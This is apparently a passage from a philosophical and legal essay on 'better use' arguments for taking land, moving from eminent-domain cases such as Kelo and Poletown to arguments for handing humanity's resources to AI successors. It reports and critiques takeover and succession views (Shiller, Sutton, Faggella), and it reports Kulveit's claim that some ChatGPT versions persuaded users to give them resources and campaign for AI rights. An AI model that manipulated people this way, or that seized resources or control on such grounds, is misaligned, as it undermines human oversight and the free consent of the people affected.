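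The main appeals are also pending. Canada is challenging four of Young's six findings, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). British Columbia and Richmond have also appealed, while the Cowichan want title to all 1,846 acres. The law firm BLG (2026) expected that the province's Court of Appeal could hear the case in 2027. Meanwhile, the province is negotiating with the Cowichan. Premier David Eby said "the court has required us to talk", according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. and Cowichan chiefs start negotiations after landmark court ruling on title* (2026).

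An appeal court in New Brunswick took the opposite view in December 2025, in a case brought by the Wolastoqey Nation. It held that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land, because that would "sound the death knell of reconciliation" with other Canadians' interests. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the Wolastoqey's appeal. CFJC Today's *Ruling against Aboriginal title on private land is allowed to stand* (2026) quotes British Columbia's attorney general, who thought this gave the province a "clear path" to winning its own appeal. A lawyer for the Cowichan suggested that the judges may have preferred to decide the question after a full trial. Declining to hear an appeal does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling, so the question remains open nationally.

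Waldron's test would give different results for different parts of this land. If the city returned an empty lot, no family would lose its home, so the Cowichan's claim to have it back looks as strong as ever. Homeowners have a better case for staying, since many have built their lives there and had no part in the original grants. But even they could move to another suburb if the government paid them fairly, so their case depends more on attachment than on need. Montrose has the weakest claim. Its warehouses probably produce far more than a summer fishing village did, but the company could take compensation and build elsewhere, unlike the Fs after the drought.

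## Homes taken for development in Detroit and New London

Officials who take land by eminent domain rely on the override form of the better-use argument, since they pay for land they admit belongs to someone else. Governments have long taken land this way for roads, railways and reservoirs, including the one behind the Tellico Dam. In Detroit and New London, Connecticut, they took ordinary homes because they expected private companies to bring jobs and tax revenue to the land.

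### Setting the price and justifying the taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". American courts read these words as requiring that the taking serve a public use and that the government pay for the property. The payment is normally the market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

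Appraisers estimate market value from the land's "highest and best use", the most productive use that is legal, physically possible and financially feasible. Suppose a house would sell for $200,000 as a home, but the zoning also allows shops and a shop developer would pay $350,000 for the lot. A government that takes the house owes $350,000, even if the owner never thought of selling it for shops.

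The test only sets what the owner receives and gives the shop developer no right to the lot, even though the phrase sounds like a better-use argument. The claim that a new use would be better falls under the other condition, public use, where officials give it as their reason for taking the land. Owners usually get no share of that improvement, because courts generally exclude any value that the government's project adds. If a lot becomes worth $1 million only because a city has cleared the neighbourhood for a factory, the owner is entitled only to what it was worth before.

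### A home worth $300,000 to its owner

Market value also leaves out whatever a home is worth to its owner beyond its price. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect ownership. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the owner's consent by paying a price set by a court or another public body. A property rule protects a homeowner against a private developer, but only a liability rule protects the homeowner when the government uses eminent domain.

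Suppose an owner values her home at $300,000 and its market value is $200,000. One developer has a project for the site worth $1 million, and another has a project worth $250,000. Either developer would pay for the land.

| | Project worth $1 million | Project worth $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | A sale at between $300,000 and $1 million | No sale |
| Liability rule at market value | The project goes ahead | The project goes ahead |
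| Developer's gain under the liability rule | $800,000 | $50,000 |
| Owner's loss under the liability rule | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Change in total value under the liability rule | Up $700,000 | Down $50,000 |

The larger project doesn't need eminent domain, since the developer can offer $400,000 and leave both sides better off. Taking the home would only move the owner's share of the gain to the developer. The smaller project can go ahead only by force, and it destroys value. So with one owner and competent bargaining, the power to take changes what gets built only when the owner values the home more than the developer values the project.

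A government could pay more than the market price. Since 2006 Michigan's constitution has required at least 125 percent of market value for a person's main home. In this example that comes to $250,000, which would leave the second developer with no profit but still allow a project worth $280,000. Asking owners what their homes are worth to them would not work either, because they would have reason to exaggerate.

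The best defence of eminent domain concerns projects that need land from many owners. Suppose a developer needs ten homes for a project worth $4 million, and the owners value their homes at $3 million altogether, leaving $1 million of gain to share. If nine owners sell for $300,000 each, the developer can pay the tenth up to $1.3 million before the project makes a loss. Every owner therefore has a reason to sell last. If several hold out for that price, nothing gets built, even though a deal could have benefited the developer and all ten owners. Calabresi and Melamed used a similar example, about a town that wants a park, to explain why the law might replace a property rule with a liability rule.

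An owner bargaining for $1.3 million is hard to distinguish from one who simply doesn't want to leave. Developers can also get around holdouts by buying through agents without revealing the project, or by signing contracts that take effect only if enough owners agree. Cities answer that these methods often fail in older towns because the land is divided into so many small plots. Vicki Been and Yun-chien Chang add the "hold-inclined" owner, who would sell land for a homeless shelter but fears what the neighbours would think. The holdout argument is strongest for railways and pipelines, where one missing plot can break the route, and much weaker for a factory that could be built elsewhere.

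### Poletown and the Detroit airport

In 1980 General Motors told Detroit that it would close two large plants and replace them in a southern state unless the city made a good enough offer. Detroit chose the Poletown neighbourhood for a new plant. Its residents were mainly first- and second-generation immigrants, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit*. Berliner (2004), in *Home, Safe Home*, counts more than 1,000 homes, 600 businesses, many churches and a hospital. Other accounts put the number of businesses nearer 140 and the number of people displaced at about 4,200. The city expected the plant to employ about 6,000 people.

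Residents sued, and in March 1981, ten days after hearing the case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to two. *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit* (1981) held that a city could condemn homes for a private company's plant in order to add "jobs and taxes to the economic base", because the main purpose was to relieve unemployment and General Motors' profit was incidental. The majority said that courts should look harder at a taking that benefits a particular company, but found the public benefit here clear enough.

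Justice Fitzgerald dissented in *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit*, arguing that the city was taking land from some private owners to give it to another. He warned that no property would now be safe, "however productive or valuable to its owner". The other dissenter, Justice Ryan, objected that General Motors had dictated the site and the timetable. He put the public cost at more than $200 million, while the company was to pay about $8 million for the land.

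The plant opened in 1985. Ilya Somin, a law professor who opposes such takings, reports that it never employed more than about 3,600 people, roughly 60 percent of the number promised. At peak employment, the public had spent about $55,000 per job, a figure that does not subtract the jobs lost in the businesses the city demolished. The plant did keep thousands of people at work in a city that was losing its industry, and General Motors might have left without it. But the company's alternative was to build on open land in the South, so much of the employment Detroit kept would otherwise have gone to people in another town. The holdout problem existed only because the company wanted a site inside a crowded city.

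Wayne County relied on *Poletown* when it planned a business park beside Detroit's main airport. Quimbee's *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* reports a forecast of 30,000 jobs and $350 million in tax revenue. Most owners sold willingly. Those who refused held about 2 percent of the acreage, according to Michigan Municipal League's *Legal Defense Fund Top 25*, and the county filed nineteen lawsuits to take their land.

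This looks like a textbook case of holdouts, but the county lost. In Michigan Supreme Court's *Wayne County v Hathcock* (2004), the judges unanimously overruled *Poletown*. Justice Young, whom the Mackinac Center quotes, reasoned that every business contributes something to society, so the old standard "would validate practically any exercise" of eminent domain for a private company. He thought a government could still transfer land to a private owner in three situations:

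- nobody could otherwise assemble the land for something like a railway or a pipeline;
- the public keeps control over how the new owner uses the property;
- the condition of the land itself, such as a dangerous slum, justifies taking it.

A business park met none of these conditions. Developers build business parks all over the United States without taking anyone's land, which is good evidence that holdouts rarely make them impossible.

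### *Kelo v. City of New London*

The US Supreme Court ruled the other way a year later. New London had lost more than 1,500 jobs when the Navy closed a research centre in its Fort Trumbull neighbourhood in 1996. By 1998 its unemployment rate was nearly double Connecticut's, and its population was the lowest since 1920. That year the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next to Fort Trumbull. The New London Development Corporation, a private non-profit that planned development for the city, designed a hotel, offices, shops, marinas and about 80 new homes for 90 acres nearby. It forecast that the plan would create more than 1,000 jobs.

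Most owners sold, but nine people with 15 properties refused. Susette Kelo, a nurse, had moved there in 1997 and improved a house with a view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery was born in her house in 1918 and had lived there ever since. Nobody suggested that the homes were in bad condition. The trial judge let the city take four of the properties for offices but protected the other 11, which were on a plot that the plan vaguely set aside for "park support". Connecticut's highest court allowed the city to take all 15.

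In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city by a vote of five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a city may not take one person's property just to give it to another, even if it pays the owner, but may do so for a public purpose. He relied on a 1954 decision that let Washington, D.C., clear a slum and a 1984 decision that let Hawaii transfer land from a few large landowners to their tenants. He saw no reason to treat economic development differently. The owners asked the Court to require at least a "reasonable certainty" that the promised benefits would follow, but Stevens refused because he thought judges should not second-guess a city's forecasts.

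Stevens did not endorse the simplest better-use argument, that a city may transfer one person's property to another merely because the new owner would use it more productively and pay more tax. He wrote that such a transfer would raise "a suspicion that a private purpose was afoot". But New London had adopted a comprehensive plan before it knew who most of the private beneficiaries would be. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, stressed these facts and said that courts should strike down a taking whose public benefits are only a pretext for favouring a private party.

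Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied in dissent that the majority's reasoning did not depend on those facts. If a forecast of jobs and taxes is enough, a city can make the same forecast about a single plot, and nothing prevents it from "replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton". The city's lawyer, Wesley Horton, had accepted a very similar example at oral argument. O'Connor distinguished the earlier cases because the slum and the concentration of land in Hawaii were harming the public, whereas Kelo's house harmed nobody. Stevens pointed out that the Washington case had also allowed the government to take a department store in good condition. His reply weakens her reading of the precedents but does not supply the limit she asked for.

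Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, would have allowed a taking only if the government owned the property afterwards or the public had a legal right to use it. He also argued that no payment could make up for "the subjective value of these lands to the individuals displaced". In the example above, that value is the $100,000 missing from the owner's compensation. He expected poor people to suffer most, since they have less political power and are less likely to put land to its "highest and best social use". Among families of known race displaced by urban renewal between 1949 and 1963, 63 percent were not white.

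The holdout defence also fits these owners badly. O'Connor noted that they were not asking for more money and did not oppose development in the area. They wanted to stay. The override form requires a gain large enough to outweigh that wish, and the majority accepted the city's prediction of such a gain without checking it.

### What New London built

Pfizer opened its building but announced in 2009 that it would move its staff across the river to Groton. The rest of the plan mostly failed. The Fort Trumbull neighbourhood was still vacant a decade after the ruling, according to The Day's *Fort Trumbull neighborhood remains vacant a decade after city took land* (2015). The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented Kelo, puts the public cost at more than $80 million. Supporters of the owners moved Kelo's pink house to another part of the city, where it still stands.

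Flooding rules, rather than a lack of interest, caused some of the delay. Penney's *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects* reports that a state certificate limited the peninsula to 84 homes in 2000 and 104 in 2011, and that officials later raised the limit to 604. The city then approved 500 apartments and gave the developer nearly $6.5 million in tax breaks over 20 years, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The city's development agency, RCDA, said the developer expected to start building in early 2025. A visitor who photographed the area that July found a new community recreation centre, according to inversecondemnation's *Kelo site Ft Trumbull* (2025).

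Even if the 500 apartments eventually house many more people than lived on the land in 2000, that would be a poor defence of the taking. The city promised offices and more than 1,000 jobs, and the residents lost their homes about twenty years before anyone needed the land. The city could have let them stay and offered to buy their homes once a developer was ready to build.

One failed project might be bad luck, but there is some broader evidence. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Gary Wagner studied 29 years of takings in New York City. *Introduction to the Yale Journal on Regulation Symposium on the Twentieth Anniversary*, by Claeys, Schleicher and Somin, reports their finding that takings for economic development brought no measurable increase in employment or business growth and no benefit to neighbouring areas. The study covers only one city, and small effects are hard to detect in so large an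 economy. But the cities' case depends on large effects, which should have been visible.

### State reforms and power lines for data centres

In *Kelo, Popularity, and Substantive Due Process* (2011), Stevens called *Kelo* "the most unpopular opinion that I wrote" in 34 years on the Court. *Justice Stevens Adds Fuel to the Fire* (Dorf 2005) reports that two months after the ruling, he told lawyers in Las Vegas that his legal judgment was "entirely divorced" from his view of whether the plan was wise. Horton thinks the public was wrong to distinguish this taking from one for a road. If a road had run through Kelo's house, he told a reporter in The Day's *Need to boost New London's tax base lost in fight*, "no one would have said a word". He is right that she would have lost just as much, but she and everyone else could use the road, and a road has to run somewhere.

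Forty-five states passed laws limiting eminent domain in response to *Kelo*, more than for any other Supreme Court decision, according to Claeys and colleagues. Some banned takings for economic development, while others kept an exception for "blight", which they defined so loosely that it could cover an ordinary neighbourhood. Public anger may have mattered as much as the laws. Levine-Schnur and Wagner found that takings for economic development fell by 90 percent in New York City, although New York State passed no restrictive law.

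Four current justices have shown interest in revisiting *Kelo*, but the Court has so far declined. In March 2025 it refused to hear an appeal from a property owner in Utica, New York, whose land a public agency had condemned for a neighbouring developer's car park. *20 Years Later* (Keller, 2025) reported that *Kelo* was still intact that December. In June 2026 the Independent Institute's *Kelo's Legacy* (2026) urged governments to restrict eminent domain.

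The newest disputes concern electricity for AI data centres. Georgia Power plans a transmission line that needs more than 300 parcels, some with homes on them. The company estimates that data centres will use 70 to 80 percent of the line's power, and other homes and businesses the rest, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*. One family facing a forced sale called it theft. In Pennsylvania, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Eminent domain triggers stress, anxiety in hotbed of data center activity* (2026) describes a mother who worries about electromagnetic fields and the value of her property.

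*Government can seize private land* (Uko, 2026) explains that utilities can take land for such lines, subject to state law and the public-use requirement. Overruling *Kelo* would probably not help these families. O'Connor accepted takings for public utilities, and a line that serves all customers would probably pass even Thomas's stricter test. A line also has a holdout problem, because one refusal can block the whole route. The owners have a stronger argument that the line may not be necessary. If most of the power is for a few companies that could build elsewhere or generate their own, the public may need a much smaller line, or none for many years. Owners could also reasonably ask those companies to pay them more than market value.

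### Timber from Tlingit land

Kelo and her neighbours could insist on payment because nobody doubted that they owned their homes, but the Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit clan of 60 to 70 members in Alaska, could not. The clan claimed more than 350,000 acres of land and 150 square miles of water. *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, recounts that in 1947 Congress authorised sales of timber in the Tongass National Forest "notwithstanding any claim of possessory rights". The government then sold trees from the claimed land to a pulp company, and the clan sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

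In 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three against the Tee-Hit-Ton. Justice Stanley Reed held that the government may end Indian occupancy without paying unless Congress has specifically recognised it as ownership. He relied on Marshall's opinion in the M'Intosh case and on conquest, though the United States had bought Alaska from Russia and had never conquered the Tee-Hit-Ton in a war. He also compared their use of the land for hunting, fishing and gathering to that of nomadic tribes. Doctrine of Discovery's *Tee Hit Ton Indians v. United States (1955)* quotes his statement that compensation Congress chose to give Indians was "a matter of grace, not because of legal liability".

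Reed was clearly thinking about money, since he mentioned in a footnote the government's warning that similar claims already before the courts came to $9 billion with interest. That may explain why Congress would want to limit what it paid, but it isn't evidence that the Tee-Hit-Ton had nothing to sell. The three dissenters, Justice William Douglas, Justice Felix Frankfurter and Chief Justice Earl Warren, thought Congress had already recognised the clan's rights in an 1884 law for Alaska, under which Indians were not to be disturbed in land they used or occupied.

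The main cost of the override form is that the government normally has to pay for what it takes, which gives it some reason to compare the gain with the loss. Reed's rule lets the government avoid that cost by refusing to recognise a people's title to its land. It can then take the timber for nothing, however small the gain. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar argument in *Yunupingu*, but *Tee-Hit-Ton* has never been overruled. Congress settled the Alaskan claims by statute in 1971, giving Alaska Native corporations about 44 million acres and $962.5 million.

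## The case for giving humanity's resources to AI successors

Supporters of AI successors propose that humanity should hand over its land, energy and materials to beings that do not exist yet, unlike the people who took the Tee-Hit-Ton's timber. In 2017 Shiller published a careful argument for doing so and called its conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

### Shiller's argument step by step

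The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important feature that natural minds have, including consciousness and a capacity for happiness.
2. They will be able to leave out the failings that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. Human lives are far from the best possible, and artificial lives could come much closer.
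4. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are finite, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

He concludes that once people can design such creatures, humanity should arrange its own extinction and devote its resources to them.

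Shiller takes the first two premises for granted, though he briefly argues for the first in a footnote. He reasons that neurons control what we do and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so engineers should eventually be able to build a creature that acts as we do. He accepts that people may dispute whether it would also feel as we do, but thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that it would.

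Shiller spends longer on the Future Beneficence Principle. Many people agree that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, for example by heating the climate. They believe this even though climate policy affects who is born, so the people who suffer from a hotter climate would not otherwise have existed. He argues that anyone who accepts this reason not to harm the future should also accept a reason to benefit it. If our choices determine who exists, we can hardly lower any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so avoiding the worse outcome means choosing the better one.

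An objector could reply that heating the climate is wrong because it leaves people with bad lives. A duty to spare future people bad lives does not imply a duty to replace good lives with better ones. Shiller's second argument, which partly answers this, is that nearly every policy with long-term effects helps in some ways and harms in others, so we could hardly justify any of them if benefits counted for nothing. But this shows only that benefits have some weight. A person could accept that and still think preventing misery matters far more than adding to happiness.

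The principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little by going extinct. Shiller tries to limit the loss by ruling out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring. Many people would still regard giving up children as an enormous loss, and he says nobody should stop them from having any.

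This restraint puts Shiller's argument in the surrender form, and it also makes extinction unlikely in practice. If 99 percent of people agreed with him and 1 percent kept having children, about 80 million people would be left to continue the species. He could still say that the 99 percent had done what he calls "the good and decent thing".

### Better lives and more lives

The third premise is about how good each life is, and the fourth is about how many lives the same resources can support. Suppose a region's resources can support either 1,000 humans, each with a well-being of 50 out of 100, or 10,000 artificial creatures, each with a well-being of 90.

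| Who gets the resources | Humans | Artificial creatures | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Half each | 500 | 5,000 | 475,000 | 86 |
| Artificial creatures only | 0 | 10,000 | 900,000 | 90 |

If humans keep half of the resources, total wellbeing is 47 percent lower than it could be, but average wellbeing is only 4 percent lower. Someone who wants future lives to go well on average would lose little by letting the humans stay. The case for their leaving altogether rests mostly on counting each additional life as a gain, which many philosophers reject. Shiller leaves the choice between these views open, saying that we may have reason to produce as many well-off people as possible, to make whoever exists as well off as possible, or to do something else.

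He also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence, according to which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu meant it for medical choices in human reproduction. Shiller extends it to artificial children and considers it morally irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. On this view, each of the 500 humans in the middle row is a worse choice than an artificial child would have been, however many others there are. But Savulescu's principle is about which child to have, and a couple who want to raise a human child may reasonably deny that a machine is one of the options.

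### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfections make human lives better, because achievements mean more when people could have failed. He replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that solvency will mean more to them later. If some obstacles are good for a life, designers could include those and leave out the rest. This reply is hard to resist for anyone who accepts his first premise, which lets designers choose even how long their creatures live.

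Another objection is that medicine and genetics could improve humans instead. Shiller doubts that engineers could repair human bodies and minds as well as they could build new ones, because nobody designed humans to be easy to repair. Even if they could, humans would still need food and space, and people already farm a large part of the earth's surface. The argument here depends on the premise that resources are finite, because otherwise a world of perfected humans would be as good as a world of perfected machines.

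The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have greatly reduced the diversity of other species. He adds that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. If humans are worth preserving as a species, he would accept keeping a token number in small communities. Humans would then not go extinct, but nearly all resources would still go to the artificial creatures.

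Shiller acknowledges that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he considers it ad hoc to claim that humans have value because nature produced them, and he thinks few people will accept that we owe future generations very little.

He also compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. This comparison needs more argument, because a mother can feed her own child before a cleverer stranger's child without believing anything false about either. But most people have no such relationship with humans who will live in a thousand years, so a defender of humanity has to explain why loyalty to a species is more like loyalty to a family than to a race.

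### Potential lives lost each second

The largest numbers in this debate come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives an advanced civilisation could create with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. Bostrom used these numbers to support a different conclusion.

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that the resources around each star could support 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷. These figures imply that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that computers can have experiences, he gives a more cautious estimate based on 10 billion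 biological humans around each star, which still puts the loss at more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives a second.

Bostrom's calculation counts the unused energy of stars as a loss, even though nobody suffers from it, because it compares what happens with the best that could have happened. A landlord might similarly count the rent she could have earned on an empty flat. This assumes that lives that never begin are losses. Bostrom also assumes that each good life adds to the total no matter how many others there are, and that a life is worth about the same whenever it occurs, though he says that weaker versions of these assumptions would be enough.

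By the same method, using a resource inefficiently is nearly as bad as not using it. On Bostrom's figures, a star could support 10²⁵ digital minds but only 10¹⁰ biological humans. If all these lives were equally good, a star with 10 billion happy humans around it would be almost entirely wasted. This calculation would appeal to someone who wanted to replace humanity.

Bostrom argues instead that utilitarians should care far more about whether a civilisation ever spreads through space than about when it does. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he would accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point. If the resources last for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of that time. By the same reasoning, starting ten years sooner gains only one part in 100 million, which would not justify even a one-in-100-million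 increase in the risk of never starting.

Bostrom's conclusion neither supports nor rules out replacing humanity. He defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential, and AI successors with good lives would count as such life. He also considers a version of utilitarianism on which we owe things primarily to people who exist now or will exist. On that version, potential people who never exist lose nothing, and it matters a great deal that living people survive to enjoy what technology brings. Shiller's proposal would give living people very little of that benefit.

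### Faggella and the "worthy successor"

Faggella, an AI market researcher, held his symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry the flame much further and create kinds of bliss and value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

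This is a better-use argument, though the resource at stake is control of the future more than land. Faggella also seems to think that a successor would matter more than we do. In a social media post that Kulveit (2025) quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he describes a being "above man as man is above rodents". This claim about moral status would need its own defence even if AI could spread consciousness very efficiently.

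His argument depends on whether AI would carry the flame at all. The astronomer Martin Rees made this condition explicit as a guest on Faggella's podcast. The episode, Faggella's *Martin Rees*, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". If AIs were not conscious, there would be no reason to step aside.

The people at the symposium wanted different things. Some hoped to extend human lives and enhance human minds. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said he could accept it if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. His reason is about inheritance and does not depend on AIs using resources better than we do.

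Samuel calls the movement highly influential and notes that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But attending doesn't mean agreeing with the organiser. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which suggests that the movement's view is still rare elsewhere.

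Other supporters make different arguments. The Google co-founder Larry Page appealed to fairness in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, argues that the universe tends towards systems that capture more energy, and that people should help this along. Even if this tendency were a law of nature, it would not follow that anyone ought to assist it.

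Samuel objects that value is always value to someone. Supporters can answer that conscious successors would be someone too, and that their lives would be valuable to them. That seems right, but human lives are also valuable to the humans who live them. Supporters then have to explain why humans should give way to the successors, and they cannot do so by appealing to what the universe would prefer.

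### Sutton on fairness and inevitability

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through trial, error and reward. He welcomes AI succeeding humanity but says little about whether it would make better use of resources.

At a conference in Toronto in June 2023, he spoke mainly about fairness. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that he called it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and said that people might sometimes regard them as citizens rather than tools. He excluded some systems, such as self-driving cars. If some AIs do have moral status, that is a good reason to give them rights and perhaps a share of resources. It doesn't justify giving them everything, just as a country that frees its slaves owes them a great deal but doesn't have to make its other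 inhabitants leave.

Sutton went further in 2023. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist.

He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or consensus controls how the world develops, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concludes that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will take over, so on his account the successors might be partly human.

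The last step is the least secure. Intelligence helps in getting resources, but so do laws, weapons and other people's loyalty, and a very capable system may own nothing if those who control these things do not let it. Without a world government, it is hard but not impossible to limit AI everywhere. According to Rifat, the speakers at the 2023 conference agreed that technology often seems to follow a fixed path, but that history contains unexpected reversals and people's decisions can matter.

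Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Death is inevitable, but we still want doctors to delay it. Sutton also gives reasons to welcome the change. He regards designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. The abstract of his lecture *The future of AI* recommends embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements.

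Patel replied that kinship does not settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton did not say what would make a successor's rule better than ours, so his low opinion of humanity does little to support his case.

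He comes closest to the premises of a better-use argument when he warns against a feeling of entitlement, the thought that "we are here first". He questions whether prior possession gives humanity a claim to the future, but he doesn't add that AIs would do more with it. He also says that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable. If it will happen whatever people want, those who object will have it imposed on them.

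### Leaving other people's resources alone

According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, even if advocates are right that AIs would use humanity's resources better, that alone would not entitle anyone to take them. The Clippy in the title of his *Being nicer than Clippy* is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes people apart for their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would do much the same to make the most efficient possible kind of pleasure.

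Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main interest is making paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their gardens, and the richer members own whole warehouses. Their neighbours may think this a ridiculous waste, but they have no right to confiscate the boxes. Carlsmith extends the point to a whole civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, with no suffering and not much happiness. He thinks a powerful visitor who preferred joy to paperclips should mostly leave them alone. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

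Carlsmith thinks ownership has limits. People may not torture children in their own homes, and he would extend this to digital minds on a personal computer. He leaves open how far a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help the poor, and he has no general account of how people come to own things. He thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he distinguishes competing for resources that nobody owns from killing people and taking theirs.

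Shiller could agree with nearly all of this, because he asks people to give up their resources and does not propose to take them. A stamp collector has the right to refuse a charity that asks for her money, and nobody may rob her if she refuses, but it may still be true that she ought to give. Carlsmith's argument is decisive against an AI that seizes resources because it would use them better, but it doesn't show that humanity has no reason to give them up.

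Carlsmith's view also protects AIs. He thinks that if AIs with moral status already live among us, they should have some influence over the society we share, even if their values differ from ours. He says that excluding them only because they are not human would be speciesism. He is also unusually open to respecting a sophisticated AI even if it isn't conscious. So an AI might deserve to keep what it has even if it lacks the kind of good life that Shiller's argument requires.

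Some opponents of succession argue that people may defend their own part of the universe and pursue their own goals without proving that these goals are best for the world. This has some appeal, since nobody asks a family to prove that its house is more useful as a home than as a clinic. Critics answer that AI developers could use the same argument to defend their companies, and an AI could use it to defend a claim to the whole universe. They argue that if nobody has to justify their goals, the strongest will decide what happens.

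This objection doesn't defeat the territorial reply if the reply protects only what people already hold. The founder of an AI company may keep his company, but that doesn't entitle him to use it to end other people's families. An AI couldn't acquire the whole universe without taking things from others, so the same rule would forbid it.

Two other replies to the territorial defence are harder to answer. First, people could lose control of the future through a long series of voluntary sales and contracts, without anyone crossing a boundary. Second, some people feel no closer to the humans who will live in ten thousand years than to the AIs that might live then. They do not see those future humans as "us", so they have no territory to defend on their behalf. A territorial defence may protect the people alive today and their children, but it does much less to settle who should inherit the earth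 after them.

### Why the idea spreads, and who does the persuading

Kulveit asks why the case for successors appeals to people, whether or not it is sound. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Expecting machines to surpass everything one can do is also sad. Believing that replacement would be noble or inevitable relieves both discomforts, so Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread, particularly among people close to AI development.

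This explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence against the belief, since a person may accept a true conclusion because it comforts her. One reader replied that a similar analysis would fit the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit accepted that using several ideologies as examples would have been fairer.

In an appendix, he objects directly that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to deny them this are force and trickery. He also accuses supporters of defending a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be good, and then acting as if they had shown that the kind likely to happen soon would be good. Neither objection applies to Shiller. He rules out force, and his thesis applies only once people can design creatures whose lives are significantly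 better than ours. The second objection applies much better to anyone who uses arguments like Shiller's to defend a race to build AI today.

Kulveit's point about persuasion is more troubling for the surrender form. He says some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be far more persuasive. Shiller's proposal is acceptable only if people agree to it freely. If the AIs that stand to inherit the resources also supply the arguments, people might agree because the AIs are persuasive, whether or not the AIs' lives are better. Kulveit would rather people first become wiser, individually and together, and then decide whether to hand anything over.

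### Skill and a good life

Shiller's argument works only if the successors' lives go well for them. An AI's abilities don't establish this, even if it makes scientific discoveries and so seems to have a better mind than most of us. When a system proves a theorem, we learn that it can prove it, but not whether it enjoyed the work, wanted to finish it or would have minded failing.

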